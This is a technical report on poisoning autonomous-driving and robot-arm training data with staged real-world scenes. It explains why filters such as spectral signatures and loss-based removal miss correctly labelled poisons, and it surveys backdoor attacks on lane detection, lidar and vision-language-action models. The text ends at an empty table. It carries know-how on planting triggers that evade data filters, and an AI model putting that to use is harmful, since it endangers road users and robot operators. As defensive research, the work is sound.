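# Filtering Staged Real-World Poisons out of Robot and Driving Data

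## How field recordings become training data, and what a staged poison is

Data poisoning is the deliberate insertion or alteration of training examples to change what a machine-learning model does after training. Most research on it deals with images that someone has edited or mislabelled. Models for cars and robots can also be poisoned another way, because companies train them on recordings from the field. Anyone who acts out a scene in front of a car's cameras may get that scene into the training data. Nothing in the recording is false, since the sensors worked properly and the label describes what happened.

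One defence is a filter, a procedure that scores training clips and removes or sets aside those beyond a threshold. A clip is one recorded stretch of driving or robot operation, with the sensor data and the action taken. Roboticists usually call a clip of a robot arm a demonstration or an episode. Each clip has a label, the output the model should learn for it, which may be an object's class, another vehicle's future path, or the action the driver or operator took.

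### From the vehicle to the training set

The stages are much the same across the industry. *Mcity Data Engine* (Bogdoll, Ananta and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source version built at the University of Michigan, with stages for acquisition, storage, selection, labelling, training, validation and deployment. The vehicles then run the new model, and the loop starts again. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) gives nearly the same order for its robotaxis: engineers extract the relevant data, software labels it, the model trains on it, and the result must pass simulation and a safety review.

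Selection matters most for poisoning, because fleets record far more than anyone can use. Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) reports daily uploads from more than 8 million vehicles and says most driving data shows ordinary lane following and predictable traffic, so companies search for unusual events. Rivian, an electric-vehicle maker, has its cars send pre-tagged events to the cloud, where software organises and labels them. Fortune (2025) quotes Rivian's chief executive on a data policy that identifies "important and interesting events". Motional, another driverless-car company, reports that it built a dataset of rare scenes by choosing 20,000 clips, or 105 hours, from 10,000 hours of human driving, about 1% of the total. Bogdoll and colleagues ran five object detectors over frames from roadside cameras and required three of the five to agree that a pedestrian or cyclist was present.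 They kept only the frames with several such people, which removed 99.34% of the stream.

How does a company decide what counts as interesting? Xu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training from the Perspectives of Data*, condense the common practices into one score for a scene $s$:

$$V(s) = w_r R(s) + w_u U(s \mid \theta) + w_d D(s \mid \mathcal{D}_{train})$$

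Here $R$ measures physical danger, $U$ measures how uncertain the current model $\theta$ is about the scene, and $D$ measures how far the scene is from the existing training data. The weights $w$ set how much each term counts. A scene staged to force an emergency stop could plausibly score high on all three, which is one reason staged clips are hard to tell from valuable ones.

The next step is labelling, and labels can come from people, software or the recorded action. People label most precisely, but they are slow. For *SearchAD* (2026), a dataset of rare objects and road scenes, annotators took eight months to draw about 513,000 boxes in 90 categories. Xu and colleagues recommend using people for rare and safety-critical scenes and leaving frequent ones to software, which scales well but introduces noise and misalignment. Software can sometimes draw on an outside record. In *Robot-Powered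 Data Flywheels* (2025), a robot scans library shelves, and the library's catalogue provides the labels for its images.

The usual label for a driving model is what the driver did. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Naumann, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes an NVIDIA model trained on up to 8,192 hours of recordings from three cameras. The label for each moment was the path the car took over the next three seconds, written as fifteen points. Nobody has to judge whether the path was good. *TerraTransfer* (2026) describes large-scale imitation of logged human driving, followed by fine-tuning, as the de facto recipe, and *DriveZero* (2026) notes that this makes the recorded human path the only source of supervision. *DriveZero* itself is an exception because it trains without human paths. Waymo is another: its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes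 an automatic critic that flags poor driving, after which the company generates a better manoeuvre and trains on that instead.

Robot fleets have moved in the same direction. According to *Physical AI* (2026), these data loops have worked best where success is easy to detect, because a robot can then label its own experience. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), Chao Yu's team ran 96 robots on tasks such as packing phones. The robots used a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Operators marked each episode as a success or a failure and reset the scene. The team used the recorded actions from successful episodes as labels for further training, and used failed episodes only to decide which successes to weight more heavily. In *Learning while Deploying* (2026), Wang, Li and colleagues had 16 two-armed robots learn from failures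 as well as successes, with a reward of one for success and zero otherwise, and from the moments when a person took over.

Developers then clean the data, mostly to remove mistakes. Naumann and colleagues, whose software also tagged manoeuvres such as turns and lane changes, compared two estimates of each turn's angle and inspected the disagreements by hand. In an early training stage that relied on human corrections, Yu's team discarded the first moments after an operator took control, because people hesitate and jerk the controls then. These checks catch labels that fit the recording badly, so they miss staged clips, whose labels fit perfectly.

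A poison filter normally runs after labelling and before the final training run. Many filters need a trained model to compute their scores, so the company trains once on everything, scores the clips, removes the suspicious ones and trains again. A filter can also run during training. Yu's team noticed that roughly 5–10% of the samples in their human-correction data had unusually high loss (the size of the gap between the model's output and the label). Their program skips samples above a cut-off in each batch but leaves them in the stored dataset. They did this to keep training stable, not to stop attackers, but the paper's warning that a large loss is not in itself evidence that the human action was wrong also applies to security filters.

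### Four kinds of poison

A poison is a training clip that an attacker has added or altered to change what the trained model does. Often the aim is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present. The trigger can be a particular object, pattern or manoeuvre. Without it the model performs normally, so ordinary tests don't reveal the backdoor. Poisons differ in whether the attacker altered the recording and whether they altered the label.

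| Poison | Driving example | Robot example |
|---|---|---|
| Altered recording, wrong label | Someone pastes a small square onto images of stop signs and labels them as speed-limit signs | Someone pastes the square into the camera images of a demonstration and replaces the recorded grasp with a release |
| Altered recording, correct label | Someone changes the pixels of stop-sign images too slightly for a person to notice and keeps the label "stop sign" | Someone changes the camera images just as slightly and keeps the operator's recorded movements |
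| Real object, changed label | A car films a stop sign with a real sticker on it; someone later changes the label to "speed limit" | A striped cup really stands on the table during a demonstration; someone later changes the recorded movement |
| Staged clip | A van pulls across the road and the driver brakes; nobody touches the recording or the label | Someone slides a striped box into the arm's path and the operator stops the arm; nobody touches the recording or the label |

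In standard usage, a poison is "dirty-label" if the attacker has replaced the label and "clean-label" if the original label stays (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*). Taken literally, "clean-label" covers staged clips, but researchers almost always use it to mean altered recordings with correct labels. Despite its title, *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* (Dao, Doan and Wong, 2026) uses poisons of this kind. They are correctly labelled images with imperceptible digital changes, and a real object comes in only later, to set off the backdoor. Dao, Doan and Wong also observe that earlier attacks with physical objects all relied on changed labels. For example, in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020) photographed ten volunteers wearing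 everyday items such as sunglasses and bandanas, then assigned the photographs to the wrong person.

From here on, this report covers staged clips, to which results for the other poisons apply only partly. An altered image contains traces of the alteration, however faint, and a changed label contradicts the picture, but a staged clip has neither sign of tampering. The attacker also needs a different kind of access. Someone who alters recordings or labels has to reach the data somewhere between the sensor and the training run, so access controls, checksums and audits all help. Staging a scene requires access to a public road or a shop floor, and the company's own vehicle then records the scene and delivers the recording through the proper channel.

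### The example fleet

This report uses one invented example throughout to make the arithmetic concrete. Its numbers don't come from any company, and the report includes no record of such an attack.

The example fleet has a training set of 1,000,000 clips. Of these, 10,000 are genuine rare clips, also called edge cases, which record unusual events that nobody arranged. They cover 200 kinds of event, such as an animal on the motorway or a load falling off a lorry, with 50 clips of each. Another 100 clips are staged, all at one site. In each, a van with a distinctive marking on its side pulls across the road in front of a fleet car, and the fleet car's driver, unaware of the plan, brakes. The remaining 989,900 clips show ordinary driving.

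Braking is the right response in all 100 staged clips, so an instructor reviewing them would change nothing. But the rules "brake for a vehicle across the road" and "brake for that marking" explain the clips equally well. The training set contains no clip in which the marked van is parked at the kerb and a driver passes it without braking, so nothing in the data contradicts the second rule. A model may learn either rule or a mixture of the two. If it learns to brake for the marking alone, whoever owns the van can later park it beside a fast road and make cars stop for no reason. Tests on driving and robot data partly show how often models learn such a rule.

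Validation could easily miss a backdoor. Naumann and colleagues split their training, validation and test data by geography, so that no place appears in more than one set. This is good practice because it prevents a model from scoring well by memorising streets, but it also puts every clip from one site in the same set. If the 100 staged clips land in the training set, the test set contains no marked van, and the test score is the same whether or not the model has a backdoor.

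### Measuring a filter

Three ratios describe how common poisons are and how well a filter separates them from clean clips. Suppose a dataset holds 1,000 clips, 10 of them poisons. The poisoning rate, the share of training clips that are poisons, is 1%. Suppose a filter then flags 8 of the poisons and 20 clean clips. Its recall, the share of poisons it catches, is 8 out of 10, or 80%. Its false-positive rate, the share of clean clips it wrongly flags, is 20 out of 990, or about 2%.

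Those figures are respectable for a small dataset, but the poisoning rate in the example fleet is only 0.01%, or one clip in ten thousand. With the same recall and a 2% false-positive rate, the filter catches 80 staged clips and flags 19,998 clean ones, about 250 for every poison. The flagged clean clips are twice as numerous as the genuine rare clips in the whole dataset, so it matters a great deal which clean clips the filter flags. Wenger and colleagues poisoned a quarter of the training images in their main experiments, and a filter's performance at that rate is weak evidence of how it would perform at one in ten thousand.

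The poisoning rate also depends on where in the pipeline one measures it. If selection keeps one clip in a hundred overall but keeps every staged clip, because staged clips look interesting, the rate after selection is a hundred times the rate in the raw stream.

Most filters compare clips by their feature vectors rather than pixel by pixel. A feature vector is the list of numbers by which a trained network represents a clip in one of its inner layers. In the model that Naumann and colleagues trained, an image encoder reduces each camera view to one such vector. Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but a simplified example needs only three. A network might represent a staged clip as (0.9, 0.1, 0.4), a genuine clip of a lorry stuck across the road as (0.8, 0.1, 0.4), and a clip of an empty motorway as (0.1, 0.9, 0.4). The straight-line distance from the staged clip to the lorry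 clip is 0.1, and to the motorway clip about 1.13. A filter that looks for clips far from ordinary driving would flag both the staged clip and the lorry clip.

Five families of defence use these ingredients in different ways. Spectral signatures takes all clips with the same label, finds the direction in which their feature vectors vary most, and removes the clips furthest out along it. Activation clustering sorts the feature vectors for each label into groups and treats a suspicious group, typically a small one, as poison. Loss-based removal drops clips whose training loss is unusually high or low. Influence-based filtering estimates how much each training clip contributed to a particular behaviour of the trained model, such as braking for a parked van, and removes the clips that contributed most. For partition-based certificates, a defender splits the data into disjoint partitions, trains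 a separate model on each, and has the models vote. The defender can then prove that a given prediction would stay the same whatever poisons someone added, up to a stated number.

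## Why a staged scene looks like valid rare data

Before running any of these filters, a company can check each clip individually for faults, which takes few resources compared with training a model. These checks catch broken sensors, careless labelling and some attacks, but a staged clip passes all of them.

### Checks on a single clip

One check compares readings from different sensors. If an attacker pastes a van into the camera images, the lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances) still shows an empty road at that spot, and a program can flag the mismatch. In the example fleet's staged clips, a real van stood across the road, so camera, lidar and radar all place it at the same distance.

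Software can also test whether objects moved in physically possible ways. It might reject a clip in which a car jumps two metres sideways between frames. The staged van would pass this test because it was a real van with a driver. A box that someone slides into the path of a robot arm would also pass.

Label review works well against wrongly labelled poisons. An inspector can easily remove photographs that don't match their labels, especially if the same visible object keeps appearing, as Dao, Le and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World*, an earlier version of the paper by Dao, Doan and Wong. The inspector finds no such mismatch in a staged clip, because its label correctly describes what it shows.

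People are also fairly good at spotting edits, but a staged clip contains no edit to spot. In *WaNet* (2021), which introduced a subtle way of warping images, 40 people judged 50 traffic-sign images for each of several attack methods. Half of the images were genuine, and the participants had learned beforehand how the attacks worked. They answered wrongly at most 7.7% of the time with the older methods and 28% of the time with the new warping.

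The checks still narrow an attacker's options. Someone who can't fake a van has to obtain one, drive it to the site and wait for a fleet car, which limits how many clips one person can stage.

### The harm lies in a pattern across clips

The problem with staged clips is visible only in the counts. Suppose one of the 200 kinds of genuine rare event in the example fleet is an ordinary vehicle pulling across the road.

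| | Across the road | Parked at the kerb |
|---|---|---|
| Van with the marking | 100 staged clips; the driver brakes | No clips |
| Other vehicles | 50 genuine rare clips; the driver brakes | Thousands of ordinary clips; the driver passes |

Because the cell is empty, a model can learn to brake for the marking alone. Deleting one staged clip reduces the count from 100 to 99 but leaves the cell empty, so no single clip causes the problem.

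The model may not learn that rule, since the sight of a vehicle across the road already explains the braking. Dao and colleagues ran a test close to staging, as a baseline for their more elaborate attacks. They added photographs of one person wearing sunglasses to a face-recognition model's training data, unaltered and labeled with that person's own name. They then checked whether the model mistook someone else in sunglasses for that person. In four of the five pairs of people, it never did. In the fifth, it made the mistake 35% of the time when the added photographs were 5% of the person's images, and 81.5% of the time when they were 10%.

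That fifth pair was unusual because the model already confused the two people 26% of the time before anyone added a photograph, probably because some of the target's pictures showed similar eyeglasses. When the researchers removed the pictures that most resembled the trigger, the attack largely stopped working. Faces are very different from driving clips, but the result suggests that a correct label gives some protection, and that an attacker does best by strengthening an association that the data already contain.

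### A trigger is one more feature

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) argues that if no single clip contains an error, a defender can't find one in the dataset as a whole without further assumptions.

In robust statistics, the branch of statistics that deals with corrupted data, most of the data come from a distribution whose shape the analyst knows, and an adversary supplies the rest. If adult heights follow a bell curve around 170 centimetres, an entry of 400 centimetres is almost certainly wrong, but the analyst can say so only because of the bell curve. Nobody has a comparable description of what photographs look like in general, and the same is surely true of driving.

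The paper defines a feature as any yes-or-no property of an input, such as "contains cat ears". A feature's support is the set of training examples that have the property. A backdoor trigger fits this definition. In the example fleet, "contains a van with the marking" is a feature, and its support is the 100 staged clips.

An attacker can also choose a trigger that occurs naturally. Khaddaj and colleagues took ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs, and pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cats without changing the labels. A model trained on these images was more likely to predict "cat" when a hat appeared on something else. The pasted hats were only somewhat realistic, but an attacker who photographed cats wearing real hats would remove that sign of tampering.

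Finally, some features that nobody planted act as triggers. Adding a tennis ball to an ImageNet picture can make a model more likely to label it "tennis ball", whatever else the picture shows. Khaddaj and colleagues also cite earlier work on a smaller image collection, in which antlers made models predict "deer". By most definitions these are backdoors. A detector that flags hats on cats would presumably flag tennis balls too, so a defender needs an outside assumption about how attacks differ from naturally occurring features.

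Natural triggers are common. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, examined 56 ordinary models from the internet and found 315 natural backdoors, between five and six per model. Existing scanners for implanted backdoors found at most 65 of them. A trigger-like response in a scanned model is therefore weak evidence that someone put it there.

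In *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022) searched for usable trigger objects in ImageNet and Open Images, another public collection. They built a network that links objects by the number of images they appear in together. Well-connected objects, such as jeans, wheels and chain-link fences, already appear beside many other things. The researchers then changed the labels on images containing a chosen trigger, without editing the images, and trained models on data in which one-fifth of the images were poisoned. On Open Images, the trigger produced the attacker's label 68% of the time, while accuracy on clean images was 72%, compared with 79% for models without a backdoor. The wrong labels make this attack easier than staging, but it shows that an attacker can find working triggers among objects whose presence in the data looks normal.

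### Two worlds with the same data

Suppose the example fleet drives in one of two worlds. In the depot world, a parcel firm has a yard with a blind exit. Its vans all carry the marking, and they really do pull out in front of traffic. Fleet cars record this 100 times. In the staging world, there is no parcel firm, and someone paints the marking on a van and pulls out 100 times on purpose. Suppose also that the recordings from the two worlds match down to the last pixel.

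A deterministic filter that uses only the data always flags the same clips in the same dataset. If it flags all 100 clips, it has perfect recall in the staging world, but in the depot world it discards every recording of a hazard that the cars will meet again. If it flags none, it keeps those recordings in the depot world but misses the attack in the staging world. Adding randomness doesn't help, because a filter that flags each of these clips with a probability of 70% catches about 70 staged clips in one world and loses about 70 genuine ones in the other.

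Bayes' rule puts the same point in terms of belief. Write $D$ for the dataset:

$$\frac{P(\text{staging}\mid D)}{P(\text{depot}\mid D)}=\frac{P(D\mid\text{staging})}{P(D\mid\text{depot})}\times\frac{P(\text{staging})}{P(\text{depot})}$$

The last fraction is what the defender believed before looking at the data. The fraction before it, the likelihood ratio, measures how much more probable the data is in one world than in the other. If the data is equally probable in both, the ratio is 1 and the defender's belief doesn't change. A defender who thought staging was a thousand times less likely than a depot will still think so after watching every clip. Calling the parcel firm might settle the matter in minutes, but only by adding information from outside the dataset.

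The two models are also identical, so the one from the depot world is just as likely to brake for a parked van. Anyone who noticed this could exploit it without staging anything, which is why Tao and colleagues call natural backdoors as dangerous as implanted ones. Collecting clips of drivers passing the marked van while it is parked would help in both worlds, so the company wouldn't need to know which one it was in.

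Khaddaj and colleagues make their case through examples and experiments and don't state it as a theorem. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, prove theorems about a closely related problem. In their set-up, clean examples come from a distribution $P_0$. An attacker may replace a fraction $\gamma$ of the $N$ training examples with draws from another distribution, $P_b$. The detector has to decide whether this happened, and a coin toss would be wrong half the time. If $P_0$ and $P_b$ are identical, no detector can beat the coin. Otherwise, even a detector that knows both distributions errs with a probability of at least

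$$\frac{1}{2}-\frac{\gamma N}{2}\,\mathrm{TV}(P_0,P_b)$$

where TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. In the example fleet $\gamma N$ is 100, so the bound is $\frac{1}{2}-50\,\mathrm{TV}$. At a distance of 0.001 the detector must be wrong at least 45% of the time. At 0.01 the bound reaches zero and rules out nothing. An attacker with 100 clips therefore has to match the clean data very closely to get any protection from this result.

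Real defenders know less than that detector. Pichler and colleagues also consider a detector that knows the clean distribution but not the attack, and must work against every attack. For a public dataset of traffic signs, keeping its error to 10% would take more than $10^{369,904}$ training images, even if clean and poisoned data barely overlap. They conclude that universal detection is hopeless, but that detectors for particular kinds of attack do work.

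### What each defence assumes

Every family of defence gets around the impossibility by assuming something about the poisons or about the clean data.

| Defence | Assumption | Do staged clips fit it? |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures and activation clustering | Poisons have feature vectors that lie apart from those of clean clips with the same label | Partly: they lie far from ordinary driving, but so do genuine rare clips |
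| Loss-based removal | The model learns poisons unusually fast or unusually slowly | Not reliably: the labels are right, so loss depends on how unusual and how repetitive the scenes are |
| Influence-based filtering for the strongest feature | The trigger affects the model more than any natural feature with equally many clips | Only if the backdoor works well and no natural feature matches it |
| Partition-based certificates | Poisons are few, and the model can do without any small group of clips | Often few enough to fit the first half; the second half fails for events with only 50 clips |

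The assumption about feature vectors has held up poorly with real objects. In their earlier study of faces, Wenger and colleagues compared their models' internal activity for photographs with and without the trigger object, and found correlations from 0.33 to 0.86. They suggest that sunglasses and bandanas, unlike digital patterns, are already among the features of clean photographs. A marked van likewise still has the features of a van. When they tried the same defences on their relabelled ImageNet and Open Images pictures, activation clustering found 9.7% of the poisons. Spectral signatures found 65%, but retraining without the flagged images lowered the trigger's success by only 4% on average.

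Loss-based removal is appealing largely because it can catch wrong labels. If a model has learned what stop signs look like, a stop sign labeled "speed limit" will have a high loss, at least at first. A correct label doesn't conflict with what the model has learned, so it doesn't raise the loss for this reason.

Khaddaj and colleagues defend their assumption that the trigger is the strongest feature by noting that any stronger feature would make a better trigger, and a filter would then have no reason to flag the weaker one. This ties the assumption to the attack's success, which is sensible because a staged scene that fails to change the model doesn't need to be filtered out. But the assumption doesn't help a filter tell a staged scene from a real one, since a real depot could produce a feature of exactly the same strength.

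Khaddaj and colleagues doubt that models can perform well using only well-supported features, because many important features appear in only a few examples. In the example fleet, a certificate guaranteeing that no 100 clips can change a prediction would also mean that the 50 clips of animals on the motorway can't change it.

Some defences rely on assumptions that don't hold for staged scenes. One kind searches for a small trigger, but a staged trigger can be as large as a van. Another relies on poisons not improving the model's accuracy on clean data, but staged clips may well improve it, since they show a driver braking correctly for a blocked road.

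### When the data give a backdoor away

*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) works out when a backdoor is possible and when a defender can detect one, for models that choose between two labels. In their setup, a trigger is a change to an input that leaves its true label the same, and the attacker adds triggered examples with the wrong label to the training data.

Whether a backdoor is possible depends on the model's memorization capacity, which is the number of separate sets of inputs outside the normal data that the model could label in any way while still getting the normal data right. A backdoor exists if this capacity is at least one for the triggers available to the attacker, and none can succeed if it is zero. Take a simple model that adds up ten weighted features, three of which are always zero in normal data. The weights on those three can take any value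 without changing the model's output on normal data, so the capacity is at least three. The marking on the van is like those three features, because no clip of ordinary driving contains it. The number of poisons an attacker needs doesn't grow with the amount of clean data, so a poisoning rate of one in ten thousand is no protection in itself.

To detect a backdoor, the defender must know in advance which triggers the attacker could use, and then train the model to answer correctly on every training example under each of them. Mislabelled poisons make this impossible, because the model must still answer "stop sign" when a sticker is added to a clean stop sign, while the poisoned examples label a stop sign with a sticker as "speed limit". With enough data and enough poisons, the loss stays high and the defender rejects the dataset. If the loss comes down, the defender has a model that ignores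 the triggers. In a small trial on handwritten digits, the loss rose with the share of poisons. Manoj and Blum also prove that, under similar assumptions, filtering out enough poisons and learning a backdoor-resistant model are nearly equivalent, in that a method for one yields a method for the other.

Staged clips cause no such clash because their labels are right, so this test wouldn't detect them. Training a model to respond the same way with and without the marking might still help, although the theorem doesn't cover correctly labelled poisons. It should remove the model's reliance on the marking, and nobody would have to find the 100 clips first. But someone would have to guess that the marking is the trigger, when it could be any object or manoeuvre that a person can stage.

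*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that if an attacker can install a trigger rule through mislabelled data, a defender with full access to the model can reconstruct the rule. This result again applies only to wrong labels. The defender also needs as many labelled examples of the trigger as the attacker used, and getting them is the main difficulty with staged clips.

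### Limited sites, props and time

The example of the two worlds makes the defender's task look harder than it is, because no real attacker could match a natural dataset exactly. An attacker has one van or a few, a handful of sites and perhaps some weeks. A real parcel firm's vans would also appear parked, at traffic lights and in other towns. If the marking appears at only one spot and always across the road, the likelihood ratio is no longer 1. Suppose that one real depot in 20 would leave such a lopsided record, and that nearly every staging would. The ratio is then about 20, so a defender who initially thought staging a thousand times less likely than a depot should now think it 50 times less likely. Those odds justify a closer look at the site but are far too low to justify deleting the clips.

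This kind of detective work is compatible with the indistinguishability argument, which rules out a filter that reads only the data and works for any data and any trigger. The argument leaves room for filters that exploit the limits of actual attackers or use records from outside the dataset. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) construct provably undetectable backdoors in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, but their attacker trains the model. They expect that an attacker who only poisoned the data would probably leave something to detect.

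Pichler and colleagues advise defenders to assume that the attacker knows the defence and adapts to it. Here, the attacker could hire a second van or use a different road, but each such step costs money and adds people who might reveal the attack.

Genuine hazards also cluster, which is a harder problem for the defender. A blind exit produces near misses at one spot, often with the same vehicles. Data selection increases the resemblance. A company that keeps 1% of its recordings discards clips of parked vans as uninteresting, so a real depot's vans may also appear in the training set only when they pull out. The discarded clips would distinguish a real depot from a staged one, so a search for concentrations by site and source has to use the raw stream, if the company still has it.

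## What attacks on driving and robot data have shown

Researchers have implanted backdoors in models that control robot arms, detect vehicles, find lane markings and predict where other drivers will go. Some of these attacks needed very few poisons. The researchers edited the recordings rather than staging scenes and, with one exception, also replaced the labels. Four of the six studies used public driving datasets that other people had recorded, so the researchers couldn't stage training scenes.

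### Robot arms

The poisons least like a staged clip come from an experiment with an inexpensive robot arm. In *!Imperio, smolVLA*, Bühler and Schutera (2026) recorded 400 episodes of the arm picking up a Lego brick and placing it on a black square. They trained smolVLA, a small open-source vision-language-action model, on 320 of these episodes plus zero, one or three poisons. Three poisons were enough for the attack to work. The trigger was an odd word in the written instruction, and in each poison the researchers had replaced the operator's movements with one fixed posture.

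| Poisoned episodes | Success without the trigger word | Success with the trigger word |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 50% | 27.8% |
| 1 | about 50% | 6.7% |
| 3 | about 50% | 0% |

The trigger word nearly halved the success rate even without any poisons, possibly because the model performs poorly on unfamiliar wording. The poisons therefore explain the fall from 27.8% to zero, but not the whole fall from 50%. The arm made 90 attempts for each trigger-word figure and succeeded 25, 6 and 0 times.

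The arm's movements are better evidence of a backdoor than its success rate. With one poisoned example, the arm still moved roughly as it should but usually failed to finish the task. With three, it locked into the implanted posture, which unfamiliar wording alone is unlikely to cause.

Three poisons among 323 episodes is a poisoning rate of about 0.9%. It's an open question whether a larger dataset would need the same share of poisons or only the same number. Bühler and Schutera calculate that poisoning 1% of a community collection of 22,900 episodes would take about 230 poisons, but they cite research in which 250 poisons worked on language models of very different sizes. In the example fleet, 1% would be 10,000 clips, a hundred times as many as the attacker staged, though the attacker's 100 may be plenty if only the number matters.

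Bühler and Schutera tested no defence. Each of their poisons repeats a single still image for the whole episode, so a simple check for frozen video would probably catch them all. It would not catch a staged clip, because the scene moves.

In *State Backdoor*, Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used a less conspicuous trigger, the arm's starting posture. They changed this posture in some training episodes and replaced the recorded actions. Across five models and five real-world tasks, they report an attack success rate above 90%, where success means that the robot fails. An arm might fail from an unfamiliar posture even without poisoning, just as smolVLA often failed when given an unfamiliar word, so the poisoned model should be compared with an unpoisoned one starting from the same posture.

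The attacker in this study is someone like a maintenance technician, who has a legitimate reason to reset the arm's joints and does not need to put an object in front of the cameras. A filter that compares only camera images could miss the trigger, so a company that filters robot data should include the joint readings in its feature vectors.

### Vehicles in lidar scans

In *MOBA* (2026), Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues attacked models that draw boxes around vehicles in lidar scans. They added a simulated sign to the rear window of vehicles in a small part of the training data from KITTI, a public driving dataset. They then shrank or deleted those vehicles' boxes in the labels, which taught the models to misjudge or overlook vehicles with the sign.

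For the test, the researchers built the sign, disguised it as a "Baby on Board" sticker and made about 500 new recordings of it on a real car. The version of the attack that shrinks the box scored 90% to 94% on three lidar models and about 96% on a model that also uses a camera. These scores measure how much the boxes shrank.

The researchers also reran two earlier lidar attacks using the same sign, and the attacks scored only 34–50% on the lidar models. They blame the low scores on the attacks' original simulations, which ignored how real materials reflect a laser. The sign's material also mattered, since paper versions scored only about 50% on the model with a camera. An attacker who stages scenes avoids the simulation problem because the fleet's sensors record the real object both before and after training. The earlier attacks' low scores are therefore no reason to think staging would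 fail.

Staging couldn't produce the same result as this attack. If a fleet records a car with a strange sign and labels it honestly, the label has a box of the right size around the car. Training on more such clips would, if anything, make the model better at detecting cars with that sign.

### Lane markings

A lane-detection model takes a camera image and outputs the positions of the lane boundaries. *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2022) describes the first backdoor attack on such models. The trigger was a pair of traffic cones in an unusual arrangement. The researchers searched common driving datasets and did not find that arrangement, so it is comparable to the marking on the van in the example fleet.

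The researchers inserted the cones into between 20 and 100 of the 3,626 training images (0.6% to 2.8%) and redrew the lane boundaries to lead the wrong way. They measured the angle between the road's true direction and the direction implied by the model's output. With 20 poisoned images, the cones turned the predicted direction by 16 to 25 degrees on average, depending on the model. With 100, the range was 21 to 25 degrees, so the extra 80 added little.

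The control results are clearer than those for the Lego robot. Unpoisoned models were off by about 3 degrees at most on images with the cones, so the cones alone had little effect. On images without cones, the poisoned models did as well as the unpoisoned ones.

Liao, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, made the edits harder to see. They used an image generator to add a patch of mud or a small cone to the road in the images, and changed the labels so that the labeled lanes moved sideways, turned or disappeared. Most of their tests used a poisoning rate of 10%, but they also tried rates from 1% to 15% on CULane, a dataset that includes busy city streets.

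In the sideways version, one model placed 64% of lane points where the attacker wanted them at a poisoning rate of 1%, and 74% at a rate of 10%. The same model placed only 74% of lane points correctly on clean images, so at the 10% rate it had learned the false lanes about as well as the real ones.

Liao and colleagues also photographed real cones on four closed roads, by day and by night. The attack succeeded 57% of the time on 100 of these images. They expected a drop, since the model had trained only on generated cones and public images. Here too, a staged clip would let the model learn from the real object.

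### Labels that only look correct

Han and colleagues also built a version with correct annotations, but it relied on altered images, so it is less like staging than it sounds. A reviewer who opens one of these training images sees an ordinary road without cones, and lane boundaries drawn in the right place. Lane-detection software shrinks each image before training, and the shrunken versions of these images show a different road, with the cones on it and a bend in the opposite direction.

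The attack shifted the predicted direction more than the first attack did on two of the four models, and slightly less on the other two. With the cones in view, the poisoned models were off by 21 to 35 degrees, compared with about 4 degrees at most for unpoisoned ones. In a road test, a small unmanned vehicle mistook a right-hand bend for a left-hand one and drove into trees. Han and colleagues present their road tests as examples and give no success rate.

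The annotation is correct for the stored image but wrong for the shrunken image the model learns from. The model is still fitting a false label, so the result is little evidence about training on correct ones. A defender could also detect the trick by comparing each image before and after shrinking, which Han and colleagues suggest but leave to future work. That comparison wouldn't catch a staged clip, which shows the same scene at either size.

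The attack most like staging targets trajectory prediction, in which a model predicts another vehicle's path from a few seconds of observed traffic. In *Adversarial Backdoor Attack by Naturalistic Data Poisoning on Trajectory Prediction* (Pourkeshavarz, Sabokrou and Rasouli, 2023), the trigger is a rare but physically possible manoeuvre by the vehicle nearest the automated car. The label is what that vehicle did next, so whoever drives it can choose the label without anyone having to falsify data.

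Pourkeshavarz and colleagues, however, falsified the recorded data. They replaced the vehicle's future path with a harmful one, such as a turn towards the automated car, and redrew the lanes so that the false path appeared to follow the road. Each poisoned clip is internally consistent but shows something that never happened. A company with a reliable map of the place could spot the redrawn lanes, but a manoeuvre that was really driven would create no such mismatch with the map.

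The researchers tested six models on two public datasets. They counted an attack as successful if it made a prediction more than one metre worse than an unpoisoned model's, an error that could put a car outside its lane. At a poisoning rate of 5%, the attack succeeded in 74–91% of triggered scenes, measured by average error along the path. That rate is about 10,300 driving sequences in Argoverse, the larger dataset, and would be 50,000 clips in the example fleet, far more than anyone could stage with one van.

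The researchers also chose the scenes likely to influence the model most. When they poisoned random scenes on Argoverse instead, the success rate at 5% was between 70% and 86%. The results for random scenes are the better guide to how well a staged attack would work, because someone waiting for a fleet car can't choose among 200,000 recorded scenes.

The evidence is mixed on whether the attack by Pourkeshavarz and colleagues is unnoticeable, as they claim. On clean scenes, the average error of HiVT, the most accurate model on Argoverse, rose only from 0.66 metres to between 0.75 and 0.88. MMTransformer's error roughly doubled, from 0.70 metres to between 1.39 and 1.56, which a developer who compared the model with an earlier version would surely notice.

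The results for higher poisoning rates are hard to trust because the paper reports the same sixteen success rates twice, once for poisoning rates from 5% to 50% and once for one to four attacking vehicles. At least one set is probably a copying error. The main results confirm the figures for 5%.

### How the defences fared

Most of the defences in these studies try to repair a model or clean up an image, and don't remove training clips.

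| Study | Defence | Result |
|---|---|---|
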